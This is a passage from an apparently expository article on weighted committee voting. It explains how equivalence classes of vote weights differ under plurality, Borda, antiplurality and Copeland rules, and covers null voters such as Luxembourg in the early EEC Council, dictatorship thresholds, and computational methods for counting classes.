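| cab, abc, bac | 10 | 4 | 10 | a, after a tie | w₁ ≤ 2w₂ + w₃ |
| abc, bca, bac | 11 | 11 | 2 | a, after a tie | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ + w₃ |
| abc, bca, bca | 10 | 11 | 3 | b | w₁ < 2w₂ + 2w₃ |

The two profiles with ties together force an equation, w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃. Substituting it into the first condition gives 2w₂ + w₃ > w₂ + 2w₃, which simplifies to w₂ > w₃. Substituting it into the last gives 2w₂ + w₃ < 2w₂ + 2w₃, which simplifies to w₃ > 0. All the other inequalities, including those from the remaining 212 profiles, then hold automatically. The class therefore consists of the weights

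(2w₂ + w₃, w₂, w₃) with w₂ > w₃ > 0,

and their rearrangements among the three voters. It includes (7,3,1), (8,3,2) and (9,4,1).

This class is so thin that changing one weight by a single vote can move a committee out of it. A committee with weights (50,20,10) belongs to the class, but if voter 1 gains one vote, c beats a by 102 to 101 at the second profile in the table. If voter 1 loses one vote, b beats a by 109 to 108 at the third. Neither change would affect decisions under plurality, because voter 1 has more than half of the votes in all three cases.

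The inequalities also determine the shape of a class. If two lists of weights satisfy them, so does their voter-by-voter sum. For example, (5,2,1) and (8,3,2) add up to (13,5,3), which is also in the class. In geometric terms, the classes are convex. Kurz and colleagues explain that if one plots the vote shares of three voters in a triangle, each class consists of points, line segments or areas with straight edges. The class of (5,2,1) consists of line segments because its members must satisfy an equation.

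### What happens when the number of alternatives grows

Plurality, antiplurality, Borda and Copeland coincide for two alternatives, and so do their equivalence classes. With more alternatives, the classes differ. The following table lists whether the shareholders with weights (6,5,2) make the same decisions as they would with one vote each:

| Rule | 2 alternatives | 3 alternatives | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
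| Copeland | yes | yes | yes |
| Plurality | yes | no | no |
| Antiplurality | yes | no | yes |
| Borda | yes | no | no |

Kurz and colleagues prove a general result for each rule.

Under the Copeland rule, the classes of equivalent weight distributions stay the same however many alternatives there are. If two distributions always lead to the same decision between two alternatives, they also elect the same winner from any larger number.

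To see why, suppose two distributions elect different winners from five alternatives at some profile. The Copeland winner depends only on the results of the ten pairwise votes, so at least one of these must end differently, say b against d. If one deletes the other three alternatives and leaves each voter's order of b and d as it was, the two distributions disagree about a choice between two alternatives. (If alphabetical tie-breaking hides the difference, swapping b and d in every ranking reveals it.)

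Conversely, if two distributions produce different winners from the same rankings of a and b, they still do so when c, d and e are added at the bottom of every ranking. The new alternatives lose to both a and b, so the vote between a and b still determines the winner.

Distributions as different as (33,33,33) and (49,49,1) therefore always elect the same Copeland winner, whether there are two candidates or fifty.

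**Plurality classes stop changing once there are as many alternatives as voters.** Four voters can have at most four different favourites. If two weight distributions produce different plurality winners from ten alternatives, at least six of the ten have no first places, and deleting six of those does not affect either result. The two distributions therefore already differ with four alternatives. Distributions that differ with four alternatives also differ with ten, because adding six at the bottom of every ranking changes no first places.

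Before that point, classes can split. For example, with four voters and three candidates, the weights (2,2,2,1), (4,4,3,2) and (5,4,4,2) always produce the same plurality winner. At least two voters must name the same candidate. If only one pair agrees, its candidate wins. If the voters form two pairs, the pair without voter 4 wins, and three voters always beat one. With four candidates, each voter can name a different one. The weights (2,2,2,1) then produce a three-way tie, (4,4,3,2) a two-way tie, and (5,4,4,2) an outright win for voter 1's favourite. A fifth candidate cannot separate the weights any further.

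**Antiplurality has only n classes once there are more alternatives than voters.** Each of the n voters votes against one alternative, so at least one alternative has no votes against it. The winner is the alphabetically first alternative that no voter with a positive weight ranks last. The size of a positive weight therefore doesn't affect the result. The classes are (1,0,…,0), (1,1,0,…,0) and so on up to (1,1,…,1), and differ only in how many voters have positive weight.

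With three voters and three candidates, the weights still matter. If the shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes each rank a different candidate last, the candidate with 2 million votes against it wins, so the smallest shareholder gets its worst outcome. With equal votes, the three candidates would tie. When there are four candidates, at least one is ranked last by nobody, so this situation can't arise, and some classes that were distinct merge.

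**The number of Borda classes keeps growing.** Adding an alternative that every voter ranks last gives each of the others one more point per vote, which leaves their order unchanged. Weights that lead to different Borda decisions with three alternatives therefore still do so with four. New differences also appear. Kurz and colleagues prove that with m alternatives, the weights (1,1,0,…,0), (2,1,0,…,0) and so on up to (m − 1,1,0,…,0) all belong to different classes, so the number of classes grows without limit as m increases.

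The proof compares two alternatives, a and b. Voter 1, with j votes, ranks b first and a second, which puts b ahead by j points. Voter 2, with one vote, ranks a first and b in k-th place, which puts a ahead by k − 1 points. Both voters rank a above the remaining alternatives, so only a or b can win. If j is smaller than k, a wins, possibly on a tie-break. If j equals k, b wins. Any two of the weight distributions therefore produce different winners for a suitable choice of k.

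For example, with five alternatives, voter 1 might submit bacde and voter 2 acdbe. With weights (3,1,0), a and b tie at 13 points and a wins the tie-break. With weights (4,1,0), b wins by 17 to 16. With more alternatives, voter 2 can rank a further above b, and each additional point between them makes the winner depend on a new ratio of weights.

Mayer and Napel extend the result to all scoring rules in which each rank is worth strictly more than the next. If the ranks are worth s₁ > s₂ > … > s_m = 0 points, they use the weights

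(s₁ − s_{j+1}, s₁ − s₂, 0, …, 0) for j = 1, …, m − 1,

which reduce to (j,1,0,…,0) under Borda. With four alternatives and scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0, these are (2,2,0,…,0), (3,2,0,…,0) and (5,2,0,…,0). The proof is the same, except that a voter's weight now has to compensate for unequal steps between the scores.

The condition that scores strictly decrease is essential. Mayer and Napel mention the Eurovision Song Contest, where each voter awards 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and gives nothing to the remaining songs, so n voters can give points to at most 10n songs. The argument for plurality therefore applies here too, and the classes stop changing once there are 10n songs.

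### Why the Copeland result does not extend to Black's rule

The Copeland result does not extend to every rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Kurz and colleagues give a counterexample, *Black's rule*, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

Take the weights (6,4,3) and (4,4,2). In both distributions every voter has less than half of the votes, so any two voters form a majority and the two are equivalent for two alternatives. Now let the voters submit cab, abc and bca. In both committees, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. There is no Condorcet winner, and Black's rule turns to the Borda scores:

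| Weights | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,4,3) | 6 + 8 + 0 = 14 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 | 12 + 0 + 3 = 15 | c |
| (4,4,2) | 4 + 8 + 0 = 12 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 | a |

The two weight distributions also produce different winners for the same profile under two other rules. The *maximin rule* elects the alternative whose lowest vote total in any pairwise contest is highest. With weights (6,4,3), these lowest totals are 4 for a, 3 for b and 6 for c, so c wins. With weights (4,4,2), they are 4, 2 and 4, and a wins the tie. The *Kemeny–Young rule* elects the top alternative in the group ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. The winner is again c for (6,4,3) and a for (4,4,2).

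Black's rule, maximin, Kemeny–Young and the Schulze rule all depend on how many votes each side has in a pairwise contest, at least when there is a cycle. In the shareholders' majority cycle, for example, the Schulze rule gave different results for the weights (6,5,2) and equal weights. Copeland's rule uses only who wins each contest, and the list of winning coalitions is enough to determine that.

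### Null voters: the case of Luxembourg

A *null voter* is one whose ranking never affects who wins. Even a voter with a positive number of votes can be null.

The standard example is the yes-no voting rule used by the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every country except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so any group without Luxembourg had an even total. If that total fell short of 12, it was at most 10, and Luxembourg could raise it only to 11.

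Luxembourg may not have been powerless in practice. *Null players in weighted voting* (Keszthelyi, 2024) summarises a 2018 article by Mayer, who found it implausible that a country would have had no power for nearly fifteen years without anyone noticing. Mayer found that the Council made most decisions by simple majority and rarely used the weighted rule in this form. In areas where the treaty did not require an initial proposal, at least four countries also had to vote in favour. France, Germany and Italy then had enough votes but were one country short, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. This double requirement is equivalent to the single weighted game [10; 3,3,3,2,2,1].

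Mayer also considered that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg might have agreed on a position by majority and then cast their 5 votes together. In that case, Luxembourg and the Netherlands could outvote Belgium and then pass a proposal with Germany and Italy. This argument is weaker than Mayer's evidence about the rules because it assumes that the three countries voted as a bloc. Either way, the example shows that a positive weight does not guarantee influence.

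Luxembourg lacked power because of the quota as well as its weight. If 9 of the 17 votes had been enough, it could have turned the 8 votes of two large countries into a majority. Raising the quota can also take power away. In the company with 6, 5 and 2 million shares, the smallest shareholder has as much power as the others under simple majority, but becomes null if a proposal needs 10 million votes. The two largest can still pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the smallest shareholder's help. If the requirement rises to 12 million, all three shareholders have to agree, so the smallest has a veto.

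According to Keszthelyi, Barthelemy and colleagues found that the probability of a null voter in yes-no games with few voters can be very high and depends strongly on the quota. Null voters can be hard to recognise in large games. Matsui and Matsui proved that checking whether a given voter is null is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast in all cases unless P = NP.

### How many votes make a dictator

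A committee that chooses from several alternatives may also have null voters because one member is too strong. If one voter's top alternative always wins, that voter is a *dictator* and all other voters are null. The number of votes a dictator needs depends on the voting rule.

Consider a scoring rule with scores s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_m, and a voter with a share x of all votes. In this voter's ranking, its favourite f is ahead of its second choice g by s₁ − s₂ points per vote. The others can do the most damage if they all rank g first and f last, which puts g ahead by s₁ − s_m points per vote. The voter is therefore a dictator exactly when

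x · (s₁ − s₂) > (1 − x) · (s₁ − s_m).

The voter's lower-ranked alternatives are no more able to beat f than g is, since f is at least as far ahead of them as it is of g. If the two sides are equal, f and g can tie, and f then loses if g comes first in the alphabet.

Under plurality, both differences in points are 1. The condition becomes x > 1 − x, so a dictator needs more than 1/2 of the votes, regardless of the number of alternatives.

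Under Borda, the first difference is 1 and the second is m − 1. The condition becomes x > (m − 1)(1 − x), or

x > (m − 1)/m.

A dictator therefore needs more than 2/3 of the votes with three alternatives, more than 3/4 with four, and more than 9/10 with ten. Kurz and colleagues also state the 2/3 threshold.

Under antiplurality, the first difference is 0 if there are at least three alternatives, so the condition never holds. Kurz and colleagues point out that even a voter with all the votes is not a dictator. Such a voter can prevent its last choice from winning, but the tie among the rest is broken alphabetically. With three alternatives, a wins unless the voter ranks it last, in which case b wins, so a voter whose favourite is c cannot get it.

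For three alternatives and scores of (1, s, 0), the condition simplifies to x > 1/(2 − s). The threshold rises with s, from 1/2 under plurality to 1 under antiplurality. In Mayer and Napel's maps of the classes, the area in which the largest voter dictates likewise shrinks with every increase in s. They describe rules with a higher s as more "inclusive". Kurz and colleagues give the example of a divided society in which seats are proportional to population and one ethnic group has slightly more than half of them. This group decides everything under plurality, while under Borda it is still dominant but can lose.

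With weights (3,1,1), voter 1 has 60% of the votes. Under plurality, this makes voter 1 a dictator and the other two voters null. Under Borda with three alternatives, 60% is not enough to make voter 1 a dictator. Suppose voter 1 submits abc and voters 2 and 3 both submit bca. Then b beats a by 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points to 6. If voter 3 submits abc instead, a wins by 8 to 6, so voter 3 is not null. The threshold for dictatorship applies to the rankings that voters submit, which may differ from their true rankings. In the first case, if abc is voter 1's true ranking, voter 1 could have made a win by submitting acb, but it would have had to anticipate what the others would submit.

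Adding alternatives can end a dictatorship because the Borda threshold rises with m. With weights (5,1,1), voter 1 has about 71% of the votes and is a dictator when there are three alternatives, but not when there are four. If voter 1 submits abcd and the other two rank b first and a last, b wins by 16 to 15. Any dictator with less than 100% of the votes eventually loses that status as alternatives are added. A voter with 99% loses it once there are 100 alternatives.

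Under Copeland and the two runoff rules, an alternative wins if members with more than half of the votes rank it first, because it wins every pairwise vote and needs no runoff.

Several voters may also have a joint majority without agreeing on a single favourite. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) consider a group of voters who all prefer the same k candidates to everyone else but rank these k in different orders. They ask how large the group must be to guarantee that one of the k wins. Under instant runoff, more than half of the votes is always enough. Under plurality, the group needs more than k/(k + 1), since its votes may be spread equally over the k candidates while everyone else votes for the same opponent. For k = 3 that is 75%, compared with 60% under plurality runoff. In their example, 57% of the voters prefer the same three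 candidates to the other two, but plurality elects one of the other two with 22% of first places. When one voter is a dictator, k = 1 and this difference between plurality and the runoff rules disappears.

### Null voters without a dictator

A voter can also be null when nobody is a dictator. Copeland's rule uses only the results of pairwise votes, so its null voters are the same as in a yes-no vote by simple majority, whatever the number of alternatives.

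Under Borda, a null voter may gain influence as alternatives are added. With weights (30,20,1) and three alternatives, the first two voters always leave any two alternatives at least 10 points apart. Voter 3 can change this gap by at most 2 points, so it is a null voter. With four alternatives, if voter 1 ranks them acbd and voter 2 ranks them bdca, then a and b have 90 points each, c has 80 and d has 40, so voter 3 decides between a and b.

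A voter is null if changing its ranking never changes the winner. This definition doesn't cover what happens when the voter leaves the committee. Keszthelyi proves that removing a null voter never changes the winner under any scoring rule, or under plurality runoff, instant runoff or Copeland.

Under a scoring rule, a winner x still wins after a null voter leaves. Since the null voter's ranking has no effect, x also wins if this voter ranks it last and gives it no points. If the voter then leaves, x loses nothing and the other alternatives can only lose points, so x still wins.

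Null voters can also be removed without changing the winner under any rule where voters never gain by abstaining. Suppose that removing a null voter changed the winner from x to y. Since the null voter's ranking makes no difference, x would win even if that voter ranked y above x. The voter would then gain by abstaining, which such a rule excludes. This condition is not necessary, because voters sometimes gain by abstaining under both runoff rules, yet null voters can still be removed.

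Keszthelyi had to invent artificial rules to find exceptions. One such rule numbers the voters and chooses a dictator according to the remainder when the committee's size is divided by a fixed number. If that number is 3, voter 2 is the dictator in a committee of five, and the other four voters are null. When voter 5 leaves, the remainder changes from 2 to 1 and voter 1 becomes the dictator.

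## Counting and mapping the distinct committees

With two alternatives, three voters can submit only 2³ = 8 different preference profiles, and a committee game is a table that names a winner for each of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables, and a computer can easily check which of them a given rule can produce with some distribution of weights. With three alternatives, the same three voters have 216 profiles, and the number of tables is 3²¹⁶, or more than 10¹⁰³, which is too many to check. A fourth voter raises the number to 3¹²⁹⁶, which has 619 digits. In general, there are m^((m!)ⁿ) tables for n voters and m alternatives.

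Almost none of these tables belong to a weighted committee, so Kurz and colleagues count the equivalence classes by combining a test for single tables with a search that rules out very large batches of tables at once.

### Testing a single table

The test takes a scoring rule and a table of winners, and looks for weights that produce the table under that rule. Let S_k(Pᵢ) be the number of points that alternative k gets from one vote with the ranking Pᵢ. The total score of k is then the sum of S_k(Pᵢ) · wᵢ over all voters. The test is an *integer linear program*, which means that it minimises a sum of whole numbers subject to linear inequalities:

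minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

so that, at every profile, each losing alternative k satisfies

- score of k ≤ score of the winner − 1, if k comes before the winner in the alphabet,
- score of k ≤ score of the winner, if k comes after it.

The two cases reflect alphabetical tie-breaking. Scores are whole numbers here, so a strictly higher score means a lead of at least one point. (If a rule gives half a point for second place, one first doubles all the points.)

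If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, the table doesn't belong to a weighted committee under this rule. If some do, the program returns those with the smallest total, which are the minimal representation. For example, weights in the Borda class of (5,2,1) satisfy w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃ and w₂ > w₃ > 0. The smallest whole numbers that meet these conditions are w₃ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 5, so (5,2,1) is minimal.

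A table can fail the test because of just two profiles. Take the plurality committee with weights (3,2,2), in which voter 1's favourite wins unless the other two voters agree on a rival. To see whether Borda could produce the same table with other weights, consider two of its rows:

- If the voters submit acb, bac and bac, plurality elects b. Borda does the same only if 2w₂ + 2w₃ > 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which simplifies to w₂ + w₃ > 2w₁.
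- If they submit bac, acb and cab, plurality again elects b. Borda does the same only if 2w₁ > w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃, which simplifies to w₁ > 2w₂ + w₃.

Together, the two conditions require w₂ + w₃ to be greater than 4w₂ + 2w₃, which is impossible. Therefore, no Borda committee makes the same decisions as this plurality committee.

Copeland's rule is not a scoring rule, but its classes are the same for any number of alternatives, so running the test with two is enough. Most classes have only one minimal representation. Kurz and colleagues report that every class has just one when there are two alternatives and up to seven voters, and that exceptions in larger committees are rare.

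### The branch-and-cut search

Even a fast test is useless if one has to repeat it 3²¹⁶ times. The *branch-and-cut* search fills in the table one profile at a time and abandons a partly filled table as soon as no weights can produce it:

1. List all profiles, and note for each one which alternatives could win under at least some weights.
2. Start with the first profile, and open one branch for each possible winner.
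3. Extend each branch by every possible winner at the next profile. Keep the extension if some weights produce all the winners chosen so far, and cut it off otherwise.
4. After the last profile, each surviving branch is a complete table. Solve the integer program to find its minimal weights.

If all three voters rank a last, a cannot win under any of the four rules. Excluding the tables in which a wins at just one such profile removes 3²¹⁵ tables, a third of the total.

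With plurality and three voters, one can carry out the search by hand. Only first choices matter, so there are 27 cases instead of 216. Let w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, which avoids counting the same committee again with the voters relabelled. Four of the 27 cases turn out to be enough:

| First choices of voters 1, 2, 3 | a wins if | b wins if | c wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, b | w₁ ≥ w₂ + w₃ | w₁ < w₂ + w₃ | never |
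| b, a, a | w₁ ≤ w₂ + w₃ | w₁ > w₂ + w₃ | never |
| b, a, c | w₁ = w₂ | w₁ > w₂ | never |
| c, b, a | w₁ = w₂ = w₃ | w₁ = w₂ > w₃ | w₁ > w₂ |

The first row gives two branches, one where a wins and one where b wins. After the second row, the branches aa, ab and ba remain. The search cuts off bb because w₁ cannot be both smaller and larger than w₂ + w₃. The third row leaves aaa, aab, abb, baa and bab. It excludes aba because voter 1 cannot have more votes than the other two together and also the same number as voter 2. In the fourth row, only baa splits, into baaa and baab. Of the 3⁴ = 81 conceivable combinations of winners, six remain, and the other 23 cases split none of them further.

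These are the six plurality classes for three voters. They are the same for any number of alternatives from three upwards.

| Class | Winners in the four cases | How the committee decides |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | a, b, b, c | Voter 1 has more than half of the votes, and its favourite always wins. |
| (1,1,0) | a, a, a, b | Voters 1 and 2 have half of the votes each. If they disagree, their favourites tie. Voter 3 has no votes. |
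| (2,1,1) | a, a, b, c | Voter 1 has exactly half of the votes. Its favourite wins outright unless the other two agree on a rival, which produces a tie. |
| (1,1,1) | b, a, a, a | Any two voters who agree win. If all three disagree, all three favourites tie. |
| (2,2,1) | b, a, a, b | Any two voters who agree win. If all three disagree, only the favourites of voters 1 and 2 tie. |
| (3,2,2) | b, a, b, c | Any two voters who agree win. If all three disagree, voter 1's favourite wins. |

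The shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes belong to the class with minimal weights (3,2,2). The largest shareholder therefore has an advantage over the other two, but the holder of 5 million shares can achieve no more than the holder of 2 million.

### Trial and error

The branch-and-cut search has to store every surviving branch, and under Borda there are too many to fit in memory once the committee grows. Kurz and colleagues used a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores, and several of their calculations ran for more than six months. For Borda, the computer ran out of memory with five alternatives, and with four voters and four alternatives.

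In these cases they used a simpler method. It goes through all lists of whole-number weights in order of increasing total, computes the table of winners for each, and records the weights if the table is new. The first weights found for a class therefore have the smallest possible total.

It is hard to know when to stop searching larger vote totals, because a total that adds no new class can be followed by one that does. Under plurality with three voters, a total of one vote gives (1,0,0), two votes add (1,1,0), three add (1,1,1), four add (2,1,1) and five add (2,2,1). Six votes add nothing, but seven add (3,2,2). The gap is longer for Borda with three voters and three alternatives, where no new class appears between totals of 24 and 27, but (12,9,7) appears at 28.

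Trial and error therefore produces only a lower bound. Mathematicians can calculate a total beyond which no new class can appear, but Kurz and colleagues note that it is far too large for practical use.

### How many committees there are

The table below gives the number of classes, excluding the trivial case in which nobody has any votes. Plain numbers are exact. The sign ≥ marks a lower bound that Kurz and colleagues believe is exact, because their search had found nothing new for a long time. The sign > marks a lower bound that they expect a longer search to raise.

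| Voters | Alternatives | Copeland | Antiplurality | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 51 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 505 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | ≥ 2,251 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 34 | 5,255 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 36 | > 635,622 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 36 | > 635,622 |
| 5 | 2 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 263 | 852 | > 1,153,448 |
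| 6 | 2 | 138 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 6 | 3 | 138 | ≥ 33,583 | > 147,984 | > 1,153,448 |

Two of the Borda bounds appear twice. Weights that lead to different Borda decisions with four alternatives still do so with five, so the bound for four alternatives also holds for five. Adding a voter with no votes turns any committee of five into a committee of six, so the bound for five voters also holds for six.

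For two alternatives, Kurz and colleagues also counted 1,663 classes with seven voters, 63,764 with eight and 9,425,479 with nine. Earlier researchers had counted classes only for up to six voters. Even under simple majority rule, the number of distinct committees grows very quickly with the number of voters.

The gap between the rules also widens as voters are added. With four voters and three alternatives, there are almost four times as many plurality committees as Copeland committees. The ratio rises to about 32 with five voters, and the lower bound for six voters implies a ratio of more than 1,000. Borda has far more committees than either rule, with over 150 times as many as plurality for four voters and three alternatives.

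A complete list of distinct committees can replace a general proof. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a voting paradox suspected to occur under plurality. If it occurs in none of the 34 plurality committees with four voters and three alternatives, it requires more voters or more alternatives. Similarly, because there are 36 plurality classes for four voters and at least four alternatives, voting power can have at most 36 different distributions, whatever measure one uses.

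### The triangle map

For three voters, a map can show how large the classes are and where their boundaries lie, which the number of classes does not. Each distribution of votes consists of three shares that add up to 100%, so it can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each voter's share grows from zero along one side of the triangle to 100% at the opposite corner, and all three shares are equal at the centre.

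Under Copeland, the three lines on which one voter has exactly half the votes divide this triangle into four equal triangles. In each corner triangle, one voter is a dictator, and the middle triangle is the class (1,1,1). The lines between the four triangles belong to (2,1,1), except for their endpoints at the midpoints of the sides, which belong to (1,1,0).

Plurality has the same corner triangles, but its middle triangle is divided among three classes. Only the centre still belongs to (1,1,1). The class (2,2,1) occupies the three lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides, where two voters tie for the largest weight. The rest of the middle triangle belongs to (3,2,2). Of plurality's six classes, only the dictatorships and (3,2,2) cover any area. The other four consist of points and lines, so they require exact equalities between weights.

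Under antiplurality with three alternatives, the corner regions shrink to single points, the sides form the class (1,1,0), and the centre is (1,1,1). The lines from the centre to the corners, on which two voters share the smallest weight, form the class (2,1,1). The remaining area belongs to (2,2,1), in which one voter has fewer votes than either of the others. With four or more alternatives, the lines inside the triangle disappear, leaving only the corners, the sides and the interior as distinct classes.

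### A map of the 51 Borda classes

The triangle consists of six identical parts, one for each way of ordering the voters by weight, so mapping the part where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ is enough. Its corners are the centre of the triangle, the point where voters 1 and 2 each have half of the votes, and the point where voter 1 has all of them. Mayer and Napel published such a map for Borda with three alternatives, labelled with the minimal weights of each class.

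One can reconstruct it from the places where two alternatives tie. Under Borda, each vote puts one of two alternatives ahead of the other by either one or two points. A tie therefore requires an equation such as w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃, in which each weight counts once or twice. Eight of these equations describe lines through the mapped part:

- w₁ = w₂ + w₃
- w₁ = w₂ + 2w₃
- w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃
- w₁ = 2w₂ + 2w₃
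- 2w₁ = w₂ + 2w₃
- 2w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃
- 2w₂ = w₁ + w₃
- 2w₂ = w₁ + 2w₃

They divide it into 16 areas, separated by 22 line segments that meet at 13 points. Each area, segment and point is a separate class, which makes 51 classes in total. The weights (5,2,1) lie on one of the segments, which is part of the line w₁ = 2w₂ + w₃. Voter 1 is a dictator when w₁ > 2w₂ + 2w₃.

The map makes it easy to find the class of a given distribution. Mayer and Napel use the example of (4,4,3), which corresponds to shares of 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. Since voters 1 and 2 have equal weights, the point lies on the edge of the map that runs from the centre to the distribution (1,1,0). Along this edge, the share of each of the two larger voters rises from 33.3% to 50%:

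| Share of voters 1 and 2, each | Class |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | (1,1,1) |
| between 33.3% and 40% | (3,3,2) |
| 40% | (2,2,1) |
| between 40% and 50% | (3,3,1) |
| 50% | (1,1,0) |

When the two largest members each hold 4/11 of the weight, or about 36.4%, the committee belongs to the class (3,3,2). The boundary at 40% comes from the equation 2w₁ = w₂ + 2w₃. The left side is smaller than the right for both (4,4,3), with 8 against 10, and (3,3,2), with 6 against 7, so both distributions are on the same side of the boundary.

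Geometry also explains why trial and error found (12,9,7) late. The class of (12,9,7) is a very small triangle with corners at (5,4,3), (4,3,2) and (3,2,2), and no smaller whole-number weights fall inside it.

With more alternatives, each vote can create more possible score gaps between any two of them, and the additional lines produce 505 classes for four alternatives and at least 2,251 for five. For other scoring rules with three alternatives, Kurz and colleagues drew maps by evaluating 282,376 weight distributions on a fine grid, which took several weeks of computing time. They coloured each point according to the voters' influence, so two different classes can have the same colour if influence is distributed the same way in both.

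### Scoring rules between plurality, Borda and antiplurality

The scoring rules (1, s, 0) for three alternatives run from plurality at s = 0 through Borda at s = 1/2 to antiplurality at s = 1. (One sentence in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* reverses the two ends, but the rest of the paper has them in this order.) Since Borda has many more classes than the other two, one might expect the number to rise steadily towards the middle and then fall. Mayer and Napel found a different pattern:

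| s | Classes with 3 voters | Classes with 4 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 6 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 163 | > 61,143 |
| 0.2 | 163 | > 83,416 |
| 0.3 | 155 | > 49,359 |
| 0.4 | 147 | > 83,526 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 51 | 5,255 |
| 0.6 | 217 | > 56,045 |
| 0.7 | 221 | > 34,858 |
| 0.8 | 217 | > 63,930 |
| 0.9 | 229 | > 52,694 |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 5 | 19 |

For three voters, the graph of the number of committees is M-shaped, with Borda at the low point in the middle. The number changes abruptly at the three special values. It is already 163 at s = 0.01 and still 229 at s = 0.99. Near Borda, it is 146 at s = 0.49 and 216 at s = 0.51.

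The numbers for four voters fit the same pattern. Mayer and Napel stopped these calculations after one to two months, so differences between the lower bounds don't show which rule has more classes. But even the smallest bound, 34,858, is more than six times the exact number for Borda. For five or more voters, the number of Borda classes is also unknown, and the available bounds are not enough to compare the rules. No later publication appears to have extended these counts.

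The lines on which two alternatives tie explain part of the pattern. Under the rule (1, s, 0), one vote can separate two alternatives by three different amounts:

- 1, if it ranks one first and the other last,
- 1 − s, if it ranks them first and second,
- s, if it ranks them second and last.

Two alternatives tie if one voter's weight, multiplied by one of these amounts, equals the sum of the other two voters' weights, each also multiplied by one of these amounts. Each of the three voters can have any of the three amounts, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. The three combinations with the same amount for all voters describe the same line, which leaves 25. Any of the three voters can oppose the other two, so the triangle map has up to 75 lines.

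For Borda, s and 1 − s are both 1/2, so there are only two different amounts. Two of the 2³ = 8 combinations describe the same line, which leaves 7 · 3 = 21 lines in total. For plurality and antiplurality, one of the amounts is 0 and the other two are both 1. Only six lines then remain inside the triangle, so they divide the map into fewer classes. On three of these lines, one voter has as many votes as the other two together, and on the other three, two voters have equal weights.

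This accounts for the low numbers at 0, 1/2 and 1, but not for the exact height of the M or the higher peak on the right. Not every line is a real boundary, since a tie between a and b makes no difference if c has more points than either. Under antiplurality, for example, if one voter ranks a last and the other two rank b last, a tie between a and b is irrelevant because nobody has voted against c. Antiplurality therefore has no boundary at half of the votes. Mayer and Napel leave a full mathematical explanation of the pattern to future research.

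The number of classes can also be a misleading measure of how much weights matter. Going from s = 0 to s = 0.01 increases the number from 6 to 163, yet the winner stays the same at all 216 profiles for the shareholders with 6, 5 and 2 million votes. Their plurality winner always leads by at least 1 million votes, while second places can add at most 0.13 million points, from 13 million votes at 0.01 points each. Most of the new classes are narrow strips along the old boundaries, where plurality would produce a tie or near-tie.

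Small classes need large weights. For three voters, seven votes are enough to represent every plurality class, and 28 are enough for every Borda class. At s = 3/4, one class has minimal weights of (57,16,2), which total 75.

### Buying shares, switching parties and polling errors

Additional votes increase a shareholder's influence only if they move the committee across a boundary on the map, so they have no effect within a large class. Kurz and colleagues point out that the incentive to buy voting shares, or to persuade a member of another party to switch sides, is greatest where boundaries are close together. The same consideration affects the choice between ordinary shares and preferred shares without voting rights.

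Suppose the company with 6, 5 and 2 million shares issues new ones, and only the second shareholder buys them. Before the purchase can affect any choice between three candidates, this shareholder needs:

- under Copeland, 3 million new shares, to reach half of the total,
- under plurality, 1 million, to draw level with the largest shareholder,
- under Borda, a single share.

Under antiplurality, no purchase is large enough, because all that matters is that the third shareholder has the fewest votes.

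The Borda result arises because (6,5,2) is one of the 13 isolated points on the map. If the shareholders submit abc, bca and acb, a and b tie at 16 million points each, and a wins the tie-break. If the second shareholder had one more share, b would get two more points and win.

Borda responds to smaller changes in weight than plurality does, but each change affects fewer profiles. Under Borda, the single extra share changes the winner at 6 of the 216 profiles (about 3%). Under plurality, the million new shares change it at 24 profiles (11%), since the second shareholder's favourite now wins half of the cases in which all three name different candidates. Counting classes therefore shows how often a change in weights can make a difference, but not how large the difference is. Kurz and colleagues similarly point out that Borda's sensitivity matters little in practice if the profiles at which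 similar weights lead to different winners rarely occur.

Party switching works the same way, except that one party loses the vote that another gains. In a parliament with blocs of 60, 50 and 20 seats, a member who moves from the largest bloc to the second changes no plurality decision, because the largest bloc still leads by 59 to 51. Under Borda, if the blocs have the same rankings as the shareholders in the last example, the switch turns a tie at 160 points into a win for b by 161 to 158. A member considering the move would therefore have a stronger bargaining position under Borda.

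Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on the institution's purpose. Kurz and colleagues note that it can encourage parties to campaign and investors to buy voting shares, but that one must weigh it against other properties of a rule, such as how much information voters have to provide. A large number of classes also helps someone designing a federation of three states who wants their influence to match their populations, because a close match is more likely with 51 classes to choose from than with five.

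For opinion polls, large classes are an advantage. Suppose a pollster estimates that three blocs make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the voters, and wants to predict how they would choose between three candidates. The rules differ in how far the estimates can be off before the committee might decide differently:

| Rule | Smallest error in any bloc's share that can matter | What happens at that point |
|---|---|---|
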